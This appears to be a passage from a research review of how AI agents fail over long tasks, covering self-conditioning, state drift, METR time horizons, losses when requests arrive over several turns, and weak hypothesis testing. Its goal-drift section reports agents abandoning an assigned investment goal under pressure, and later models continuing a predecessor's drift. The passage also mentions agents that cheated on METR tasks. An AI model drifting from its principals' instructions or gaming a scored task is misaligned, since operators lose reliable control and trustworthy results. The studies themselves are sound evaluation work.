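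The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure in ordinary agent tasks, where there may be no single correct next step. Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that another team had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are rough and probably too high, because an agent may repeat a mistake if it still doesn't know the right answer. Showing that the earlier mistake caused the later one requires an experiment that changes the history, as in the adding task.

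### Does length make failures more random?

If errors accumulate in different ways in different runs, long tasks should produce more varied failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models at least 30 times on most tasks and splitting their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

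Incoherence is easy to misread. Hägele and colleagues score coding agents by which of a task's automated tests their code passes. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias term, (1 − p)², and a variance term, p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore p. An agent that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time raises its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. High incoherence means that the agent's remaining errors are mostly random, not that the agent is erratic overall.

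Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on various combinations of science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. In every setting, the share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

This does not show that length causes incoherence, since models also reason for longer about harder questions. To hold difficulty constant, the team split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. They did the same for coding tasks, using the number of actions. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

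Even this comparison doesn't show whether longer runs cause incoherence or incoherence makes runs longer. An agent that has made a mistake, or cannot decide between two answers, may need more steps because the run is already going badly. A better test is to make models reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen.

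Length can still do harm when nothing corrects the errors. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm, with each step starting from the model's own previous output. Incoherence rose with each step in models of all sizes. For the larger language models, though, the results fit better with the idea that reasoning runs long mainly because the problem is hard.

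Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that this could change if developers train models on badly specified goals, which would add bias. Consistent errors are also common in some settings, and made up most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes on HotpotQA.

### Using a fact that is out of date

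In the adding task, the model had to keep one number up to date. A real agent has to do this for many facts at once, some of which depend on others. If a user raises the number of guests at an event from 40 to 60, the agent should also change the food order, the room and the budget.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *state drift* for cases in which an agent has the current information in its context but acts on an old or incomplete version of it. This differs from a memory failure, in which the agent never retrieves the information. To isolate state drift, the paper uses a version of LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, in which the prompt always contains all the evidence needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two companies classified the same 16 failures as state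 drift, making it the largest category.

The model drifted on about 5% of the questions, which may be an overestimate because human annotators tended to find less drift than the judge models did. Drift was most common on questions that required information from several conversations, where it accounted for 10 of 14 failures, compared with 2 of 8 on questions about a single updated fact. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that models handle a simple correction better than its consequences elsewhere.

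Fan and colleagues also built a much harder test, in which every conversation contains a trap. A value might change after the user has mentioned the old one many times, or a total might need recalculating because one of its inputs has changed. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly. In 64% of cases it gave the wrong answer that the trap was designed to produce. GPT-5.4-Nano did best among the models that relied on the full conversation, answering 27.7% correctly.

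The number of changes in a conversation seems to matter more than the amount of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 13.2% correct on the shorter conversations, which had about 3,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models can read. It did slightly better on the long conversations, with 17.4% correct, although they had over three times as many turns. The two sets had different mixes of traps, so this doesn't show that length helps.

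The models in this study were small or inexpensive, and most of the tests had reasoning switched off. Turning it on changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on 50 of the LongMemEval questions from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explicit record of which facts were current raised its score on the harder test to 36.3%. No comparable results are available for the strongest reasoning models, so these low scores are little evidence of how well those models would do.

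A single wrong belief about the current state of a task can also derail an entire run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could last for more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Some agents misread the delivery schedule or forgot what they had ordered. Others got stuck on an irrelevant problem and rarely recovered. The collapses did not coincide with the context filling up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause.

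Later models have run the business much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which the same company released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 on average over a simulated year. But the score is the final bank balance, which doesn't measure how often an agent misread its situation and recovered.

### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can have its facts right and still drift from its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so the agent could not pursue both. In each simulated quarter, the agent received market data along with news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent told to maximise profits, for example,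 might receive a stakeholder's complaint about the firm's environmental record. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues' drift score compares an agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour without it. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all of them drifted to some extent. Agents that had simply been told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

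Telling the agent more forcefully that this was its only goal, and that it should completely ignore the other one, significantly reduced drift in every case. With additional software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The strong effect of the wording suggests that some of what looked like drift was a reasonable reading of vague instructions. A human fund manager told to maximise profits might also respond to angry emails from the fund's owners.

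Agents also drifted in another version, where they temporarily pursued one goal as a means to the other and then had to switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the context grows. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent carries over a goal rather than an arithmetic error.

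Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps of pressure, none drifted beyond minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini did.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, and it drifted from its goal. Another model then continued from the same transcript for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to stray from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

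In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, then kept pursuing it for 10 more after it should have switched back. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within 10 steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. Still, understanding the goal but neglecting part of the work is a different problem from adopting the wrong goal.

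Some models had similar trouble with their own transcripts. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then instructed it to focus on emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to other tasks. In the main takeover experiment, every model continued from the same GPT-4o mini run. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably there after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The emergency room agent was assigned the goal of putting insured patients first, but was under pressure to treat the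 sickest first. A model that started to favour the sickest patients might have forgotten its instructions or objected to them.

When an operator upgrades an agent partway through a project or assigns parts of it to cheaper models, one model may continue from another's transcript. The experiments suggest that a strong model won't necessarily correct a weaker model's mistakes, even those it would never have made itself.

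### How long a task can agents complete?

Despite these problems, the length of task that agents can complete has risen very quickly. METR measures this with the *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

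Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). If the simple formula for compounding errors held, agents would be halving their error rate per hour of human work every four months. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) conclude that capabilities are still rising fast but getting harder to measure.

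The failures described above can persist even as time horizons rise. Each model still succeeds less often as tasks get longer, but newer models start to struggle at longer task lengths than older ones. Many of the experiments on drift and self-conditioning used models with time horizons of a few hours at most, so the same problems may now appear only in much longer tasks.

A 50% threshold is also far below what most users need. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for GPT-5 it was less than a fifth. One reason is that agents fail consistently on some fairly short tasks, so choosing shorter tasks improves reliability less than a constant error rate would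 predict.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. Nobody has measured this, and the curve may not hold that far out, but it suggests that the tasks an agent can be trusted to do may be much shorter than those it can usually do. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

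The horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the test had too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

The times humans take on tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

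Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

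Most of METR's tasks are also less messy than ordinary work: they are self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the quality of the whole result. METR's latest update includes some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

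The gap may be even larger inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from a broader index of AI capabilities, not from direct METR measurements of the same models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but METR itself cautions that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do all the work a professional does in an 8-hour day.

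A time horizon is based on scores for task outcomes. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores for those runs, but they do not measure whether the agent's understanding of the task stayed accurate.

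## Why do models settle early on a wrong reading of a request?

An agent can also go wrong before the user has finished explaining the task. People often begin with a vague request and add details later, so a model that answers at once has to guess what they left out. *Premature commitment* means settling on one reading of a request, or one hypothesis, before the evidence warrants it, and so failing to use later evidence.

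### Cutting a task into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this harms performance by giving models the same task either in one message or spread over several. The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into *shards*. The first shard gives the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail. For example, one maths problem asks how long Jay needs to build 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sharded version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in separate messages.

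GPT-4o-mini plays the user and sends the first shard. The model under test is not told that more details will follow, and it can reply in any form. A classifier decides whether the reply contains a complete answer, and if so, a program scores it. If the answer is wrong or missing, the simulated user sends the remaining shard that best fits the conversation. The conversation ends when the model gets the right answer or the user runs out of shards. The model can try again at every turn and only its best attempt counts, which gives it an advantage over a model that gets a single message and a single try.

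Rewording an instruction might also make it harder to understand, so as a control, Laban and colleagues put all the shards into one message as a list. They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each format. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, answers to maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents.

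### How much the models lost

Spreading the instruction over several messages lowered the models' scores by an average of 39%. This is a relative loss, so a model that scored 90 with the original instruction would typically score about 55. When the same reworded pieces were sent together in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the test:

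| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | Shards over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model's performance fell on every task, by about as large a share for strong models as for weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

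Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score over its ten runs of an instruction, close to its best result. *Unreliability* is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's near-best and near-worst conversations about the same instruction ended about 50 points apart.

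The small loss of aptitude offers limited reassurance, because a model can fail much more often without losing any. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten single-message runs but in only six of ten conversations. Its aptitude stays at 100, because the 90th percentile is still a success, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude is therefore much like pass@k, in that it measures whether the model can still solve the problem in its best conversations.

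Splitting an instruction across even two messages made the models less reliable. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when it received the whole instruction at once, 49 when the instruction came in two pieces, and 71 when it came in eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase levelled off after three pieces. Neither model did worse at translation when the user sent a German document two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks where each new detail changes the whole solution.

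### An early guess in practice

Laban and colleagues print one conversation in full, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant. The user first asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimates the calories in each.

The user then mentions that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model treats these as a fifth type of pastry, guesses 85 calories each and adds 17,000 calories to its list. It does the same with 300 mini blueberry muffins, guessing 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model recalculates the calories in the imaginary croissant.

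The last two messages give the calories in a normal cinnamon roll (600) and a normal muffin (450). The model correctly works out 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls and 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins, but it never adds them up, so it answers 45,000 instead of 85,000.

The invented pastries do not appear in that final number. Laban and colleagues argue that the pastries needlessly complicated the conversation, so the model lost track of the user's request for a total. This is plausible, but a model this small might have left out the last addition anyway.

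### Why early guesses do lasting harm

Laban and colleagues propose several causes, based mainly on sorting the conversations afterwards. The first is that models give complete answers too soon. On maths and Python tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered straight away, so early and late answers couldn't be compared. An early answer is usually a guess. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reuses the maths problems, notes that most of them have no determined answer until the last shard arrives.

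Some of the gap between early and late answers may come from the test's design. A conversation ends as soon as the model is right, so if its first complete answer is correct, that answer always comes at the end.

The second proposed cause is that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer on average when the model wrote them over several messages. This suggests models patch their old answers instead of starting again, and carry over parts the user never asked for.

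Long replies may also introduce assumptions that the model later confuses with the user's requirements. To test this, Laban and colleagues compared each model's ten conversations about the same instruction, which held difficulty constant. On Python tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Four other tasks showed the same pattern, but tool calls did not. It is still uncertain whether long replies cause the lower scores, since a model may write more because the conversation is already going badly.

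Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at every turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to the newest documents and only 8% were to those from the second turn.

Warning the model did not help much. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

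### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's own replies mislead it, it should do better without them. Laban and colleagues came close to testing this with a *recap*. After an unsuccessful conversation, the user told the model that its answers were wrong, repeated every requirement in one message and asked it to try again. The model then had the same information as when all the shards came in a single message, and the main difference was the earlier conversation.

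| Average over four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Shards over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats all earlier shards | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The recap helped, but both models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the shards in one message with no earlier conversation. This drop resembles self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the context make new ones more likely. The model's own earlier replies are a more likely cause than the user's earlier shards, which only repeat what the recap states, but the result doesn't prove that the replies caused the whole drop.

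Other evidence supports this. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) cites one study in which models could still answer well without their previous replies, and another in which editing selected turns sometimes improved the results. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then paste that list into a new conversation.

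### Is an early guess a mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute much of the problem to the simulated users. When the model guesses wrong, these users send the next detail instead of objecting, and the model may take this as approval. Liu and colleagues regard an early guess as a rational response to missing information, because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. Many users would also prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions.

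Laban and colleagues found rare cases in which the simulated user corrected the model. The recap is also a clear correction, but it comes only after the model has made several wrong guesses, and it didn't fully repair the conversation. A user who objected to the first wrong guess might prevent most of the damage, but neither study tested this.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a second model, the *Mediator*, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers only the rewritten request. To teach the Mediator to do this, another model compared failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks and wrote a short list of rules. One rule is that the Mediator should take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

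Liu and colleagues tested the method on four of the original six tasks, leaving out captions and summaries:

| Model | One message | Several messages | Several messages with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with one message, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.)

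The Mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5.

The Mediator may help largely because it hides the assistant's earlier replies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the user's words leave out information about what the user wants, and that neither larger models nor better training alone can make up for this. That is true at the start of a conversation, but by the last message the user has stated every requirement. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the shards as a plain list, which contained nothing about the user's habits or hidden intentions. It scored 73.9 with the Mediator, although the two test sets differed slightly.

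In the original results, models kept about 60% of their performance. Liu and colleagues, who seem to have misread this figure as the share lost, also argue that models of all sizes lose about 60%, which would suggest a common cause that greater capability doesn't remove.

Training can close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer while details were still missing. At the last turn, the training pushed the model towards the answer it would have given if the whole request had come in one message. Its accuracy on sharded tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model could already solve many of these tasks and mainly had to learn when to wait for more details.

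### Finding the turn that went wrong

Starting a new conversation removes the wrong reading, but it can also throw away useful information. Morosini and colleagues developed Loci, a method meant to remove only the mistake.

Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m." The assistant will then exclude the right flight, so every flight it proposes will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, the rejection shows that something is wrong but not which recorded requirement is incorrect.

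Loci considers each flight the user might really want. If a particular flight were the right one, every recorded requirement that rules it out would be a mistake. The method gives each flight x a probability b(x), which is usually lower the more requirements the flight breaks, because each one would need a separate misreading to explain it. The rejected flight gets a probability of zero. The chance that requirement i is wrong is then the total probability of the flights it rules out:

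c_i = Σ_x b(x) × [1 − r_i(x)]

Here r_i(x) is 1 if flight x meets requirement i as the assistant recorded it, and 0 if it does not.

For example, the assistant may have recorded that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost less than $300. Suppose six flights break only the time requirement, three break only the requirement to be direct and one breaks only the price limit. If exactly one requirement is wrong, and all the flights and possible misreadings were equally likely beforehand, there is a 60% chance that the departure time is wrong. The full method also allows for several mistakes at once, and a flight that breaks two requirements adds to the score of both.

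The assistant then considers the requirement with the highest score. If the score is high, the assistant deletes the requirement. If the score is moderate, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement, which takes one extra exchange. If the score is low, the assistant changes nothing and continues.

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on mistakes they had inserted. At the highest error rate, its top-ranked candidate was a real mistake in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. In free-form conversations, where the mistakes arose naturally, it needed 46–79% fewer additional exchanges than the best alternative to reach the right answer after a failure.

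These results depend on conditions that many agent tasks don't meet. Loci needs a list of possible answers and a separate record of each requirement, and it assumes that users answer its checks correctly. It also starts only after the user has rejected a proposal. An agent that books the wrong flight without asking first gets no such rejection, and it may keep its wrong reading even when the evidence against it is clear.

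### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team repeated the sharding test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, according to Provenance Brief's (2026) summary of the article.

The improvement on the original 39% loss may be smaller than it looks. According to The Decoder, the new figure is measured against giving the model all the shards in one message, while the 39% is measured against giving it the original instruction. Measured against all the shards in one message, the original loss would have been about 36%.

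In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score, while the much older GPT-4o-mini lost 38%. The test covered only four tasks, and GPT-5.2 did especially badly on tool calls, where its score fell from 90.2 to 35.6.

Results from other versions of the test vary widely. *SCB* (2026) tested voice assistants and found that GPT-4o Realtime lost 5 percentage points when the shards came in separate messages, though it still did better than with the original instruction. Two of the other assistants lost about 25 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve documents before answering. Losses were widespread, but for some systems much of the loss came from rewording the question, before the conversation began.

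In *ToolTurns* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups that depended on the earlier conversation. But the follow-ups were different tasks, not pieces of the first one. The judge also had no access to the evidence from earlier tasks, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported. The size of the drop for the strongest models of late 2026 is therefore unknown.

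## Do agents change their minds when the evidence goes against them?

An agent's wrong guess about a user's request can survive because the user never objects to it. An agent looking for the cause of a fault, or the rule behind some data, can correct itself by running its own tests. But it may never run a test that could refute its hypothesis, it may run one and not notice what the result implies, or it may notice and keep the hypothesis anyway.

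### Tests that cannot fail

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other triples, and the experimenter answered yes or no to each. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will get a yes for 8, 10, 12 and for every other triple that fits the guess, because all such triples increase. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the rule is broader.

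Six participants named the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the six had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that broke their current hypothesis for every one that fitted it. For the others, the ratio before their first attempt was 0.24.

Psychologists call the preference for supporting evidence *confirmation bias*. But testing the expected cases isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that its value depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule:

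| Hypothesis | True rule | Can a triple that fits the hypothesis refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the hypothesis refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two (too narrow) | Rising numbers | No | Yes, such as 1, 2, 3 |
| Rising numbers (too broad) | Even numbers rising by two | Yes, such as 1, 2, 3 | No |
| Rising numbers (partly overlapping) | Even numbers | Yes, such as 1, 2, 3 | Yes, such as 6, 4, 2 |

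Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell which row applies, and so needs both kinds of test.

### How language models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a starting triple and up to 45 turns. Each turn, the model stated its current guess and proposed a triple. The team tested eleven configurations, from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 80 games each. Five answered directly and six reasoned first.

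Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess, and the ratio of triples that broke the guess to triples that fitted it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Within each group, configurations that tried to break their guesses more often also found the rule more often. But reasoning did not make the models try to break their guesses more often. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

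The team then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model is told to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, it is told to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that it has a reason to explore both sides. In the six reasoning configurations, the remedies raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the other five, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

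Training can make the habit last longer. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then gave it hard competition maths problems with up to five retries after a wrong answer. It solved 60% of one set of problems, up from 33% before training. The gain for Qwen3-32B was small enough to be due to chance.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's original task with categories of things. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" (a bird) and "tarsius glis" (a primate). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". As in Wason's task, the first hypothesis is therefore usually too narrow, and the model has 20 turns to discover this.

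Of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of 100 games. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%, and the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano in 12%. GPT-5.2-Chat expected a yes in 27% of its tests, while the models without reasoning expected one in 66–82% of theirs. Across all twelve, models that expected a yes more often tended to find the rule less often. This pattern is partly by design, because the games favour tests that break the hypothesis, but the results show that some reasoning models look for evidence against their own guesses.

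### Meeting the evidence without using it

Researchers need to know what every possible experiment would have shown to find out whether an agent noticed and used contrary evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) meets this requirement by using simulated organisms. Each organism has a network of 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits, all with invented names so that knowledge of real biology doesn't help. The researchers introduce one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent has 31 experiments, in which it can block genes, raise or lower their activity, or switch on signals, and see how the traits respond. It must commit to a diagnosis before it can test a repair.

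All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored 55% on diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 but scored 35% on diagnosis, while GPT-5.1 scored 40% on repair and 15% on diagnosis. A repair can work without the right diagnosis because genes affect one another. If gene A is stuck at high activity and drives gene B, which raises a trait, blocking B can bring the trait back to normal while A stays stuck.

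Gogleva and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanations for the poor diagnoses, which were that agents ran too few experiments or could not get the evidence they needed. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The team also simulated every possible fault under every available experiment and found that the experiments could single out the true fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

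In 43 organisms, at least one other fault matched the initial readings, and some experiment could distinguish it from the true one. Agents ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before committing to a diagnosis, and 24.1% of those experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative. Choosing at random would have given 19.2%, so agents hardly sought such evidence. Still, in 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis, and after the first one it ran a median of 16 more. Only 30% of the diagnoses in these sessions were right.

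The 91% is weaker evidence against the agent than it sounds, because an experiment counted if it separated the true fault from any one alternative, and organisms with alternatives had 2.3 of them on average. The result may therefore not have contradicted the agent's final diagnosis. The researchers also identified these experiments using full knowledge of the network, which the agent lacked. Diagnosis was no better, at 31%, in the 14 organisms where no other fault matched the initial readings, so confusion between similar-looking faults can't be the whole explanation.

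### A repair that worked despite the wrong diagnosis

In one session, the agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three different ways, in experiments 5 to 7. Each time, the measured trait was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still diagnosed G008, and it then repaired the organism successfully. Once the diagnosis was final, the agent also ran an experiment that clearly refuted it. The trait measured 0.60, where a fault in G008 would have given 0.79.

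The two predictions were too close for any of the three early results to be decisive alone, but the results combined could still have been strong evidence. Suppose each result was twice as likely under the true fault as under G008, and the measurement errors were independent. The three results together would then be eight times as likely under the true fault. An agent that started with even odds between the two should have lowered the probability of G008 from 50% to about 11%.

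To do this, the agent has to know what each fault predicts, and Gogleva and colleagues found that models struggle with exactly this step. They took one real record of experiments for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all from Opus 4.6, and asked all seven models about the same records. They also tested the models on single results:

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
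| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record alone | 37–77% |

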